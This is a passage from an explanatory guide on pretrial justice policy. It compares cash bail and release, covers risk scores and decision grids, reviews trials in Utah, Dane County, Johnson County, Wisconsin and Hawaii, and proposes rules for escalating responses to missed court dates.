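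Both sides can cite sound research because the studies compare different things. Philadelphia mostly replaced one kind of release with another, and neither missed court dates nor new charges rose detectably. Dobbie and colleagues compared release with detention and found that release led to large increases in both while the case was open. A Kentucky program that automatically released people arrested for low-level offenses falls between these cases. Albright (2025) found in *No Money Bail, No Problems?* that the program cut the total time people spent in jail by 43 percent and raised missed court dates by 3.3 percentage points. Rearrests rose by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

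Kentucky's result is probably the best guide to what happens when a reform reduces the use of jail for minor cases. Missed court dates are likely to rise somewhat, but a court that does not yet send reminders can offset the increase by texting defendants. If 17 percent of defendants miss a date, texts that cut absences by a fifth would prevent about as many as the Kentucky program added.

The strongest practical reason to keep cash bail is that some states limit judges' power to deny release outright. A judge who considers a defendant dangerous may instead set bail higher than the defendant can pay. Ouss and Stevenson note that this practice is controversial and may be unconstitutional. The practice also fails when a dangerous defendant can pay. A detention hearing avoids this weakness and requires the judge to give a reason for jailing someone.

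## Decide who should get which response

When a response has too few places for everyone, the usual method is to rank people by risk and start at the top. This is the right order if the response removes the same fraction of everyone's risk, as the cost rule has assumed so far. For example, support that halves the risk of absence prevents 30 absences among 100 people with a 60 percent risk, but only 10 among 100 people with a 20 percent risk.

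That fraction is only an average, though, and people at lower risk sometimes benefit more. Suppose forgetful defendants have a 20 percent risk of missing court and a text halves it, while defendants who mean to stay away have a 60 percent risk and a text reduces it by a twentieth. Texting 100 forgetful defendants would prevent 10 absences, while texting 100 of those who mean to stay away would prevent 3. A court that could text only some defendants and chose those at highest risk would therefore prevent fewer absences than if it texted the forgetful ones.

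Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, found a similar pattern in a field experiment that nudged over 53,000 college students to renew their financial aid applications early. Concentrating the nudges on the students least likely to renew was detrimental, and targeting those with a middling chance of renewing worked best. A plausible reason is that many of the students least likely to renew did not intend to.

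### Four groups of defendants

Imai and colleagues propose a "triage score", which would account for what a person will do both with and without a response. They define four groups by two outcomes, Y(0) without the response and Y(1) with it. Each outcome is 1 if the unwanted event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Their example is cash bail and new arrests, but the definitions apply equally well to missed court dates.

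| Group | Y(0) | Y(1) | What the defendant would do |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 | Come to court either way |
| Preventable | 1 | 0 | Come only with the response |
| Backlash | 0 | 1 | Miss court only because of the response |
| Hopeless | 1 | 1 | Miss court either way |

Each name describes how a person would react to one response. Someone who has no way to reach the courthouse is hopeless if the court only sends texts, but may be preventable if it sends a car. Backlash could happen if a defendant lost a job because of weekly daytime check-ins, then lost phone service and stopped getting the court's messages.

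A risk score estimates the combined chance that someone is preventable or hopeless, but not the chance of each. Suppose defendants A and B both have a 40 percent risk of missing court, and the court is considering weekly check-ins with a pretrial officer. A is forgetful and has a flexible job. B works day shifts for an employer who fires people for absences. The table shows an invented breakdown of 100 people like A and 100 people like B.

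| | Safe | Preventable | Backlash | Hopeless | Miss court without check-ins | Miss court with check-ins |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 people like A | 55 | 30 | 5 | 10 | 40 | 15 |
| 100 people like B | 45 | 5 | 15 | 35 | 40 | 50 |

If a missed date costs 10,000, as in the earlier example, and the check-ins cost 500, assigning them to A saves the court 2,000 on average, while assigning them to B loses 1,500. The court should therefore assign check-ins to A but not to B, even though both have the same risk score.

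### Regret, and what nobody can observe

Nobody can observe both outcomes for one person. If A attends the check-ins and comes to court, A could be safe or preventable. Even a perfect randomized trial reveals only the last two columns of the table. If 40 in 100 people like A miss court without check-ins and 15 in 100 miss it with them, the check-ins may have brought 25 people to court and driven nobody away, or they may have brought 40 to court and driven 15 away.

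The distinction matters to a court that cares about unnecessary harm. Suppose a judge sets bail for two defendants and both come to court, but one of them would have come anyway. Ordinary cost accounting treats the two cases alike, though many people would consider the unnecessary bail order worse. Imai and colleagues allow for this with a penalty for regret. If d is the judge's decision and d′ is the alternative, the value of the decision is

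U(d) = u(d, Y(d)) + ũ(d′, Y(d′))

where u is the value of the decision and the outcome that follows it, and ũ is an adjustment for the outcome that the alternative would have produced. A judge who sets bail for a safe defendant incurs the cost of bail through u and a penalty for regret through ũ.

The formula is additive, so its two parts do not affect each other. The regret over an unnecessary bail order is the same whether or not the defendant then misses court. This restriction lets researchers calculate the average value of a policy without knowing how many people belong to each group. They need only the risk of a missed court date with and without bail for each kind of defendant. But a court that considers it especially bad to *cause* an absence cannot add an extra penalty for the backlash group alone.

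Whether regret belongs in the calculation is debatable, since the value assigned to bail already accounts for the defendant's lost money and liberty. Imai and colleagues point out that when there are only two decisions, any set of values with regret is equivalent to some set without it. A court that does not want to include regret can therefore adjust the other values instead. With three or more decisions, a court can use regret to express preferences that it could not express through the other values alone.

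### How the values change the decision

Imai and colleagues' analysis sets the loss from a missed court date after release at 1 and makes the other values adjustable. Bail itself is a loss of c, and a missed court date after bail is a loss of k, between 0 and 1. Regret over unnecessary bail is r, and regret over releasing someone who would have come to court with bail is rk.

Using a risk score to decide corresponds to setting k to zero, so that a missed date after bail counts as no harm. Bail is then better whenever the defendant's risk without it is above (c + r)/(1 + r), however little bail reduces that risk. If a missed date is equally bad after either decision, k is 1, and bail is better when the reduction in risk, multiplied by 1 + r, is larger than c. Without regret, this is the same as the cost rule.

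An invented defendant has a 35 percent risk of missing court after release and a 28 percent risk with bail. In this example, bail does a tenth as much harm as a missed court date. The better decision depends on both k and r.

| Cost of a missed date after bail | No regret | Regret of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (k = 0) | Bail | Release |
| Same as after release (k = 1) | Release | Bail |

The facts about the defendant are the same in all four cells. In the top row, adding regret favors release because most defendants like this one would have come to court without bail. In the bottom row, the calculation also penalizes the judge for releasing people who would have come to court only with bail. Bail slightly reduces this defendant's risk, so the extra penalty is enough to favor bail.

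### The Utah trial

Imai and colleagues applied the method to their randomized trial in four Utah counties, using 9,855 cases, one per defendant. In about half of the cases, the judge saw a report with the PSA scores and the local grid's recommendation. The grid recommended release without cash bail in about two-thirds of cases. In those cases, judges set cash bail 80 percent of the time without the report and 72 percent of the time with it. When the grid did not recommend release without cash bail, judges still granted it in about 15 percent of cases, with or without the report.

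Among defendants whom the grid recommended releasing and whose judges had no report, 14.0 percent of those with cash bail were arrested again within two years, compared with 9.8 percent of those released without it. This does not show that bail causes crime, because judges may have set it for the riskier defendants. To estimate what would have happened under the opposite decision, Imai and colleagues need several assumptions:

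- Among defendants with the same information on file, the judge's choice is unrelated to how they would behave under either decision.
- For every kind of defendant in the data, judges sometimes set bail and sometimes do not.
- The report affects a defendant only by changing the judge's decision.
- The decision in one case does not change the outcome in another.

These assumptions are unusually plausible in Utah because the researchers obtained everything the judges saw, and there was no hearing, so defendants could not know whether the judge had seen a report. The weakest point is probably the arresting officers' written statements, which the researchers condensed into a numerical summary with the help of a language model. If the summary left out something that both influenced judges and predicted defendants' behavior, the estimates could be wrong.

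The trial does not identify one best policy. Judges who saw the report were more lenient, so the case for showing it to them gets stronger as the assumed harm of bail rises. For some combinations of assumed values, the data are not enough to determine whether the report improves decisions.

Imai and colleagues also searched for the best simple rule, a decision tree at most two questions deep. Depending on the values chosen, it would use much less cash bail than Utah's judges did, or more. When they analyzed missed court dates with a small penalty for regret, counting an absence after bail as worse led to a rule that used substantially less bail. A risk score can't be adjusted this way because it ignores absences after bail.

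A court therefore has to choose its values before it can say which policy is better. Imai and colleagues tried a range of hypothetical values and left it to future work to obtain real ones from decision-makers. They also did not build a triage score that a court could use.

### Predicting who will benefit

A simpler approach is to estimate how much a response reduces the risk for each kind of person, then give it to those who would benefit most. This takes far more data than predicting risk. A trial needs about four times as many people to detect a difference in a response's effect between two halves of a group as it does to detect an average effect of the same size.

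*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) compares the two approaches using data from five randomized trials. The trials tested large grants to poor families in India, job training, small kindergarten classes, acupuncture for headaches, and a licorice solution for sore throats after surgery. In most of them, people at higher risk of a bad outcome seemed to benefit somewhat more, but the estimates were imprecise. In the job training trial, the benefit hardly varied with risk. Choosing people by risk generally looked better than choosing them at random, though the difference could have been due to chance in every trial.

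With the information actually available, targeting people by predicted benefit was clearly better than targeting them by predicted risk in only one of the five trials, the one on class sizes. Sharma and Wilder then simulated a much better model by letting it use information about people's outcomes, which no real program would have in advance. With that model, targeting by benefit was clearly better in all five. This result probably overstates the possible gain, because a ranking based on known outcomes also picks out people who did well by luck.

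Some agencies want to prioritize people at high risk even if others would benefit more. Sharma and Wilder tested how strong this preference has to be before an agency would rather target by risk than by benefit. Where targeting by benefit worked, the agency usually had to value help for someone at the 75th percentile of risk at least 4.5 times as much as the same help for someone at the 25th percentile. They add that an agency might also prioritize vulnerable people on principle, regardless of how much the help achieves.

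### Mental health outreach in Johnson County

The mobile crisis team in Johnson County, Kansas, could contact 100 people a month to offer mental health care, and it wanted to reach people who would otherwise return to jail. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues, 2025) describes the model that chose whom to contact and the randomized trial the county then ran to find out which people to help.

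The model predicted who would be back in jail within a year, using records from the jail, police, ambulance service, health department and mental health center. In a test on past data, 82 of the 100 people with the highest scores had returned to jail. That was only 12 percent better than a ranking based on the number of jail bookings in the previous year.

The researchers suspected that people at the highest risk might have problems too severe for this outreach to help, and that people at moderate risk would gain more. So they divided about 8,000 residents, all with recent jail stays and a history of mental health needs, into three tiers by risk. Each month the outreach team received 40 names from near the top of the highest fifth, 40 drawn at random from the middle fifth, and 20 drawn at random from the lowest two-fifths. The team did not know which tier anyone was in. A control group, selected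 in the same way, could still use the county's existing services.

Team members phoned each person and, if that failed, knocked on the door. The analysis counted everyone selected for outreach, including people the team never reached. The table gives the results for the top tier over the following year, with approximate intervals.

| Outcome | Control group | Effect of outreach | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
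| Used the county's mental health services | 16% | +10.8 points | +4 to +18 |
| Entered one of its care programs | 10% | +4.5 points | −1 to +10 |
| Needed an ambulance | 17% | −2.9 points | −9 to +3 |
| Arrested in either of the two largest cities | 24% | −6.0 points | −13 to +1 |
| Booked into jail | 51% | −3.7 points | −13 to +5 |
| Days in jail | 44.1 | −11.8 days | −25 to +2 |

Outreach clearly led more people to use mental health services. The outreach group averaged about 12 fewer days in jail than the control group, a reduction of more than a quarter, but if outreach had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 8 times in 100. Outreach had no clear effect on whether people returned to jail at all. Many of the bookings were for missed court dates, and Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that these arrests may have made an effect harder to detect. If so, the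 same people may also need reminders of their court dates or rides to court.

In the lower tiers, more people used services too, but the increase was smaller, and the effects on arrests and jail were small and inconsistent. The people at highest risk therefore seem to have benefited most, contrary to what the researchers had suspected. But the highest-scoring 100 people may not be the best ones to contact. The top-tier participants came from the extreme end of the list, and the middle tier had a far lower risk of returning to jail, so the trial provides little evidence about people just below the top, who might have benefited as much or more.

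The size of the trial is also uncertain. Rodolfa and colleagues' text gives 3,221 participants, but their table of group sizes adds up to 1,523, including 508 in the top tier. The margins of error fit the smaller figure. The pandemic also complicated the results because jail bookings fell by about 40 percent and the team replaced home visits with letters. The estimated reduction in arrests was larger for people who had at least six months of follow-up before the pandemic than for those who joined later, but neither estimate was statistically significant.

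About half of the top-tier control group did not return to jail, so roughly half of the people flagged were false positives. Here a false positive meant offering mental health care to someone who may have needed it anyway.

When the response is an offer of help, missing someone who needs it is also a harm. In a related analysis, the researchers found that among people who returned to jail, the model was 50 percent more likely to have selected white people than non-white people. They found that using separate cutoffs for each group could correct this without making the model's selections less accurate overall.

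### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

The Johnson County model served a team that had a specific response to offer. Wisconsin did much less to connect its school dropout predictions to a response. From 2012 to 2023, the state's Dropout Early Warning System estimated each middle school student's chance of finishing high school on time and labeled the student low, moderate or high risk. The state recommended that schools attend to high-risk students first. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores and did not systematically collect data on what schools did in response.

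*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) found that the state's predictions of on-time graduation were good. Of the students labeled low-risk, 97 percent graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of those labeled moderate-risk and under 70 percent of those labeled high-risk. About two-thirds of school districts looked at the scores at least once a year.

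To estimate whether the labels helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared students just on either side of the cutoff between moderate and high risk, who were nearly identical except for the label. The high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 5 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from a 2-point fall to a 12-point rise. The labels may therefore have helped somewhat or not at all. The comparison covers only students near the cutoff, so it can't show whether the system helped those at the greatest risk.

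Other early warning systems have had similarly modest results. Perdomo and colleagues describe a randomized trial in 73 schools with about 38,000 students, in which a warning system slightly reduced chronic absence within a year but had no detectable effect on suspensions or low grades.

"Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools" argues that Wisconsin did not need individual scores to decide where to send help. It compares a model built from all the available data, including data on individual students, with one that used only information about schools and districts. Of the 11 percent of students the first model ranked as most at risk, 61 percent graduated on time, compared with 68 percent for the second model. An intervention that raises every student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, except for students already almost certain to graduate, would produce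 the same number of extra graduates in either group.

The conclusion depends on that assumption. If tutoring works best for students with low test scores, for example, individual data would help a school find them. Targeting by school also misses struggling students in successful schools. But it allows other responses, such as smaller classes, and five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10 percent of its dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that targeting schools was "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes".

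The individual scores also put some students in the wrong order. Among students who actually had an 80 percent chance of graduating, the average score was about 35 percent for white students and about 60 percent for non-white students. A school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would have helped the white students before the non-white students, although both groups had the same need.

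Perdomo and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle in Wisconsin was a lack of interventions that reliably work, and that finding the students who needed help was comparatively easy. Similarly, a court might know who is likely to miss a hearing but be unable to offer anything that would get them there.

### Choosing between risk, benefit and serving everyone

An agency with a response to allocate can work through the choice in this order:

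1. Check that the response works for someone. If there is no evidence that it does, test it before paying for a better way to choose recipients.

2. Consider giving it to everyone. This is usually best when the response is cheap and unlikely to do harm. In the financial aid experiment, nudging every student raised early renewal by 6.4 percentage points in one year, from 37 percent. The best method of choosing half of the students achieved about 75 percent of that gain. It therefore gave up about 3 early renewals for every 100 students it left out, which is a poor bargain if a nudge costs almost nothing.

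3. If places are limited and the response is harmless, start by ranking people by risk. Risk is easier to predict than benefit, and in most of the trials above it was at least a reasonable guide. Reserve some places for people at lower risk and allocate them by lottery, as Johnson County did, to find out whether they benefit more.

4. Switch to ranking by expected benefit once there is enough trial data to show that it does better on cases that nobody used to build the ranking. Until then, a court can ask defendants what might keep them from coming, though it would need to test whether the answers improve its choices.

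5. Do not assign a harmful response by risk alone. Before a court uses bail or detention, it needs evidence that the response makes similar defendants less likely to miss court, and by enough to justify the harm. It should also decide how much weight to give unnecessary detention before it sees which policy those values favor.

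## Write the rules for stepping up a response

Judges decide many bail cases in a few minutes, which is too little time to compare the costs and effects of every response. Courts that use the PSA therefore make most of these choices in advance, in a decision table called the local grid. They also need rules for how to respond if a defendant later misses a court date or breaks a condition.

### Arizona's decision table

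The *PSA Decision Making Framework* (2015) is an early table for Arizona courts from the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, which paid for the PSA. Court staff first calculate a defendant's scores for failure to appear (FTA) and for a new arrest (NCA), and check for the violence flag. A defendant who has the flag, was extradited, or faces one of a list of charges such as murder, robbery or sexual assault goes straight to the top level, called "If Released, Maximum Conditions Recommended". For everyone else, staff find the cell that matches the two scores.

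| | NCA 1 | NCA 2 | NCA 3 | NCA 4 | NCA 5 | NCA 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTA 1 | Release | Release | Release | Release | Level I | Level II |
| FTA 2 | Release | Release | Release | Level I | Level II | Level III |
| FTA 3 | Release | Release | Level I | Level II | Level III | Maximum |
| FTA 4 | Release | Level I | Level II | Level III | Maximum | Maximum |
| FTA 5 | Level I | Level II | Level III | Maximum* | Maximum | Maximum |
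| FTA 6 | Level II | Level III | Maximum | Maximum | Maximum | Maximum |

"Release" means release on recognizance, and Levels I to III are increasingly strict sets of conditions. The starred cell drops to Level III if the charge is a nonviolent misdemeanor. Some cells are always empty. For example, nobody can have both an FTA score of 1, which requires a clean record, and an NCA score of 6, which requires a long one.

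None of the steps lowers a defendant's level. In the last step, staff raise it by one if the charge involves domestic violence, stalking, arson, kidnapping or the use of a weapon, among other things.

The man arrested for shoplifting has scores of 6 and 4, so he gets maximum conditions if the judge releases him. With an FTA score of 5, he would be in the starred cell and would get Level III because shoplifting is usually a nonviolent misdemeanor.

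### Value judgments in the table

Apart from the starred cell, the whole grid follows one rule. Staff add the two scores, and a total of 5 or less means release, 6 to 8 means Levels I to III, and 9 or more means maximum conditions. Adding the scores treats a one-point increase as equally bad on either scale, which the PSA does not imply. According to Calaveras County's table, a defendant with an FTA score of 5 and an NCA score of 3 has a 31 percent risk of missing court and a 22 percent risk of arrest. With the scores reversed, the risks are 19 percent and 45 percent. Arizona assigns both defendants to Level III, though the first may mainly need help getting to court.

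Choosing the cutoffs is another value judgment. In Arizona, a defendant who scores 4 on both scales gets Level III, the strictest set of conditions short of the maximum. In Calaveras County, a defendant with the same scores gets Level 1, which consists of court-date notices and the conditions that state law requires of everyone.

The lists of charges override the scores, so a person accused of robbery gets maximum conditions even with the lowest possible scores. This may be a reasonable judgment about how bad another robbery would be, but it is not a prediction that the person will miss court. In New York, people charged with violent felonies missed court less often than others.

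Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* distinguishes predictions from recommendations, which also depend on somebody's values. A statistician can check the prediction, but somebody with public authority has to choose the values. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Promoting Success* recommends that a local group of policymakers and community members help develop the table. The US Bureau of Justice Assistance asks designers whether their table helps judges find the least onerous conditions that will work. Arizona's table can't do this by itself, because it ranks conditions by severity but doesn't show how much any of them reduces either risk.

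### What judges do with the table

Judges can ignore the table, and the results depend heavily on when they do. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, used data on more than a million criminal cases to study a 2011 Kentucky law that required judges to consider a risk assessment when they set bail. The law considerably changed the kind of bail judges set but increased releases only slightly, and both changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new arrests rose somewhat.

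A recommendation can still influence a judge who is undecided. Albright compared cases in which judges did and did not get one, and found that a lenient recommendation made lenient bail decisions 30 to 40 percent more common in marginal cases. A likely reason is that the recommendation gives judges some protection if a release goes wrong, since they can point out that they followed it.

Judges can also use risk scores to justify punitive decisions. In interviews for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), judges in four large courts described citing the scores selectively for this purpose. Elections may also encourage harsher decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges up for reelection were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon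 afterward, and rates of pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

### The Dane County trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested whether giving judges the PSA scores and the local table's recommendation improves outcomes. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, staff calculated the scores in every case but gave them to the court only if the case number ended in an even digit. The court official then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant go home without paying.

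*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the scores moved decisions modestly toward the recommendations. The table shows the effect on defendants with an NCA score of 5.

| Decision | Without scores | With scores | Difference in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Signature bond | 58% | 45% | −13 |
| Cash bail up to $500 | 19% | 30% | +11 |
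| Cash bail above $500 | 23% | 25% | +2 |

None of this had a detectable effect on missed court dates, new arrests, days in jail or racial fairness. For example, 28 percent of defendants were arrested again when the court had the scores, compared with 27 percent when it didn't.

Danser and colleagues suggest two explanations. The PSA may not have separated high-risk from low-risk defendants well in this county, where people with high FTA scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low ones. Bail may also make little difference to most people's behavior. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would miss court or be arrested after a signature bond but not after a harsher bail decision. Imai and colleagues call these the preventable cases, and a better table could not have helped the other 95 percent by changing their bail.

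The scores may still have hurt some people. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) reports that in the trial's first year, 42 percent of defendants with an FTA score of 6 got bail above $1,000 when the court had the scores, compared with 20 percent when it didn't. Few defendants score a 6, so these figures are rough. But if the score predicted attendance as weakly as the final data suggest, the court had little reason to treat these people so differently.

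Greiner and colleagues found that bail varied much less from case to case when the court had the scores. This consistency is a benefit, since it is unfair for bail to depend on who is on duty. But a court can also apply a bad rule consistently.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) found that when the official in Dane County saw a recommendation and disagreed with it, the official's decision tended to be more lenient. In Utah, judges often set cash bail when the grid recommended release. A designer can't assume that overrides will be more lenient than the recommendations, or that they will be harsher.

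### Judges who override the recommendation

An override is useful if the judge knows something relevant that the score leaves out, such as a defendant's mental illness. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested how often this happens across 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The city's risk tool recommended detention for the 16 percent of defendants with the highest scores for a new arrest. Judges released 54 percent of these defendants and detained 12 percent of those the tool recommended releasing.

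A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one because more of the strict judge's defendants are in jail. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, for example, they estimated how much misconduct would have occurred if the court had instead released the 80 percent with the lowest scores. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, they relied on lenient judges and the nearly random assignment of defendants to judges to estimate the missing outcomes of people in jail.

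Judges' overrides of the tool raised misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. About 90 percent of judges did worse than the tool, and the rest did better. Nearly 70 percent would have done better by choosing at random whom to override.

The more accurate and less accurate judges overrode the tool about equally often and for similar-looking defendants, so the difference in accuracy seems to come from how they used information outside the score. The less accurate judges gave too much weight to things like an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk people after a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, they placed far more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the more accurate judges emphasized mental health, drug use and what the defendant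 could afford to pay.

A court can more easily limit the reasons for overriding the table than limit which judges may do so. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably. The two groups of judges also had similar experience and politics, though the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The study measures only how well judges predict misconduct, so a judge who overrides the tool to give someone treatment instead of jail may be right for other reasons.

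### Who receives a new middle option

Adding a response between release and jail can spare people jail, but it can also cause net-widening. Suppose a county detains 30 of every 100 defendants and releases the other 70. After introducing supervision, it detains 25, supervises 25 and releases 50. On balance, only 5 of the 25 supervised people would otherwise have been in jail, while the other 20 would have been released with no conditions.

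A designer can do this count wherever there is a good comparison group. In Dane County, bail of up to $500 is a middle option between a signature bond and higher bail. When the court saw the scores, it set bail of up to $500 for 11 more of every 100 defendants with an NCA score of 5, but the number given higher bail did not fall. On net, then, all of the extra recipients would otherwise have gone home without paying. The opposite happened at an NCA score of 3 in the first year's data. Showing the court the scores cut the use of bail up to $1,000 from 14 percent to 6 percent, and signature bonds became more common.

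When Philadelphia's bail reform replaced supervision and low bail with unconditional release, the share of defendants in jail stayed about the same. This suggests that many people given these middle options did not need them to stay out of jail.

How much net-widening a court should tolerate depends on the costs of supervision, detention and missed court dates. Suppose supervision costs 1,000 and cuts the risk of absence by 20 percent, a missed date costs 10,000, and the defendants have a 35 percent risk. The expected cost is 3,500 for plain release and 3,800 for supervision, so supervising someone who would otherwise have had plain release adds 300. If detention costs 4,000, as in the earlier invented example, supervising someone who would otherwise have been jailed saves only 200, and supervision lowers the total cost only if more than 60 percent of recipients would otherwise have been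 in jail. If detention costs 13,800, still a cautious figure given the evidence from Philadelphia and Miami, 3 percent is enough.

The second result's apparently strong case for middle options assumes that supervision never leads to jail. If the court jails one in ten supervised people for breaking a condition, the required share rises from 3 percent to 16 percent at the same price of 13,800. The county in the example has a share of 20 percent, so it would barely pass. The rules for responding to violations can therefore determine whether a new option does more good than harm.

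### The enforcement pyramid

The best-known theory of escalation comes from business regulation. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) describes a pyramid with persuasion at the base, followed by warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, license suspension, and finally loss of the license. The regulator starts at the bottom with nearly every company, moves up if the company fails to comply, and moves back down once it does.

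The argument is partly that persuasion is cheap and keeps the goodwill of companies that want to comply. It is also that a regulator whose only penalty is to close a company will almost never use it, and companies know this. With penalties between persuasion and closure, the regulator can respond credibly to a small violation, and the threat of severe penalties gives companies a reason to settle while the response is still mild.

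The pyramid depends on companies being able to comply. A defendant with no ride to court can't comply, and a harsher penalty after each absence won't provide a ride. Each absence makes it more likely that the defendant is avoiding court, but only slowly. Suppose, for example, that of 100 people who would miss court, 50 would forget, 45 would face some obstacle, and 5 would stay away on purpose.

| Stage | Forgot | Obstacle | On purpose | Share on purpose |
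|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No help | 50 | 45 | 5 | 5% |
| After texts prevent 20 absences | 30 | 45 | 5 | 6% |
| After other help prevents 20 more | 30 | 25 | 5 | 8% |

Even after two rounds of help, eleven in twelve of the defendants who still missed court were not trying to avoid it. An escalation rule for missed dates should therefore require a different kind of help before a harsher penalty, unless there is direct evidence that the defendant is hiding.

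### Swift and certain punishment in Hawaii

Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE), which began in 2004, is the most closely studied program of escalating penalties in criminal justice. A judge warned people on probation that every violation would have consequences. Those on probation took frequent, random drug tests, and a failed test or missed appointment led within days to a short stay in jail, with longer stays for repeated violations. Under ordinary probation, officers often let violations pass before eventually asking a judge to revoke probation, which could mean years in prison. HOPE was based on the idea that a small, certain penalty deters people better than a large, unlikely one.

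Hawken and Kleiman (2009) evaluated HOPE in a randomized trial with 493 people. After a year, 21 percent of the HOPE group had been arrested for a new crime, compared with 47 percent of those on ordinary probation. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance also reports 72 percent fewer positive drug tests and 61 percent fewer missed appointments. By 2015, similar programs had started in 28 states, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage*.

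The larger trial described in that article randomly assigned more than 1,500 people in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas to HOPE or ordinary probation.

| | Hawaii | Four-site replication |
|---|---|---|
| New arrests | 55% fewer | About the same, except fewer drug arrests at one site |
| Probation revoked | 53% fewer | More often at two sites |
| Cost or time in custody | 48% fewer days behind bars | Higher criminal justice costs |

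CrimeSolutions also reports that the HOPE group in the replication had more new convictions, an average of 0.5 per person compared with 0.3. The cost result comes from *Economic Evaluation of the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment*, by Cowell, Barnosky and colleagues, which used two years of data on 625 of the participants.

Poor implementation seems unlikely to explain the difference, because the evaluators rated implementation at the four sites very good to excellent. HOPE may have depended on Steven Alm, the judge who created it. If his warnings persuaded people because they trusted or feared him personally, other judges could follow the same procedure and get weaker results. But participants in the replication, who had other judges, told interviewers that HOPE helped them manage their lives.

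The comparison group may matter more. Ordinary probation in Hawaii tolerated many violations, so HOPE had a lot to improve on there. It would have had less to add in places that already responded sooner. The participants also differed. A program built around drug tests should work best for people whose crimes come from drug use, and the fall in drug arrests at one site fits this. Closer monitoring could explain some of the extra revocations, because officers who test more often find more violations, but it can't explain the whole difference from Hawaii, where revocations fell by half under the same monitoring.

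No trial has separated these explanations. The replication is a better guide to what a new program would achieve because it was three times as large and covered four places. A separate trial in Delaware also found no reduction in arrests. These results don't show that courts should ignore violations. Arrests were no higher under HOPE than under ordinary probation, so a few days in jail seems to protect the public about as well. But a court that adds frequent tests and automatic jail stays will probably pay more and may see no benefit.

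HOPE also tests only part of the pyramid. Its mildest penalty is jail, whereas Ayres and Braithwaite would start with persuasion. The HOPE trials therefore provide no evidence against a swift but milder response, such as a phone call on the afternoon of a missed court date.

### Rules to write down

A court can put its escalation rules on one page. The example below covers missed court dates, and each court would need to choose its own time periods.

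| Response | Entry condition | Ends | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text reminders | Release | When the case ends | Automatic |
| Phone call | No reply to the last text | After the hearing | Clerk |
| New date or help getting to court | Defendant reports an obstacle or misses a date | After the next hearing | Clerk or case manager |
| Supervision | Second missed date after an offer of help | After 60 days or two attended hearings | Judge |
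| Arrest on a warrant | No contact for two weeks after a missed date | When the defendant returns | Judge |
| Detention hearing | Specific evidence of a plan to flee | At a fixed review date | Judge, with a defense lawyer present |

A response should start only after an event that staff can verify, and a harsher response should also require that a milder one has failed. "High risk" is a poor condition because it remains true however well the defendant behaves. Courts should also have more than one possible response to a violation. Until about 2017, a significant violation in Dane County meant removal from the monitoring program. Afterward, a judge could leave the conditions alone, increase supervision, schedule a hearing or change the bail.

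A response with a time limit ends unless somebody renews it. Without a limit, a defendant can stay under supervision for months just because nobody has looked at the file. Wisconsin's speedy-trial law sets such a limit for people who can't pay cash bail. Greiner and colleagues report that a judge may have to convert the cash bail to a signature bond after 60 days in a misdemeanor case, or 90 days after a speedy-trial request in a felony case.

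The rules on overrides should specify who may make one and for what reasons, and require a written explanation. Requiring a supervisor's approval is not enough to keep overrides balanced. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, pretrial officers needed that approval to recommend departing from the tool, and nearly all of the departures they recommended were toward detention. A court could let staff choose a milder response on their own but reserve harsher ones for a judge. Dane County did something similar in 2017, when it stopped letting caseworkers order GPS and alcohol monitoring and left that decision to judges and commissioners.

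A defendant should step back down on a known schedule, for example by one level after each attended hearing. Arizona's table has no such rule, and in the City of New Orleans' table the violence flag only adds a level. A step-down schedule gives defendants a reason to comply and frees places for others. It also corrects some false positives, because a defendant who would have come to court anyway will soon have an attendance record that shows it.

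To appeal, a defendant needs to know which scores, charges and reasons produced the response, and someone other than the original decision-maker should hear the appeal. In Dane County, a circuit judge reviews the commissioner's bail decision. Defendants can request a review as often as every 72 hours, but in practice each case gets only one, or at most two or three. People in jail can easily miss a review they have to request, so a court that detains people should also schedule one for everyone within a few days.

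## Test the responses and re-estimate the risk

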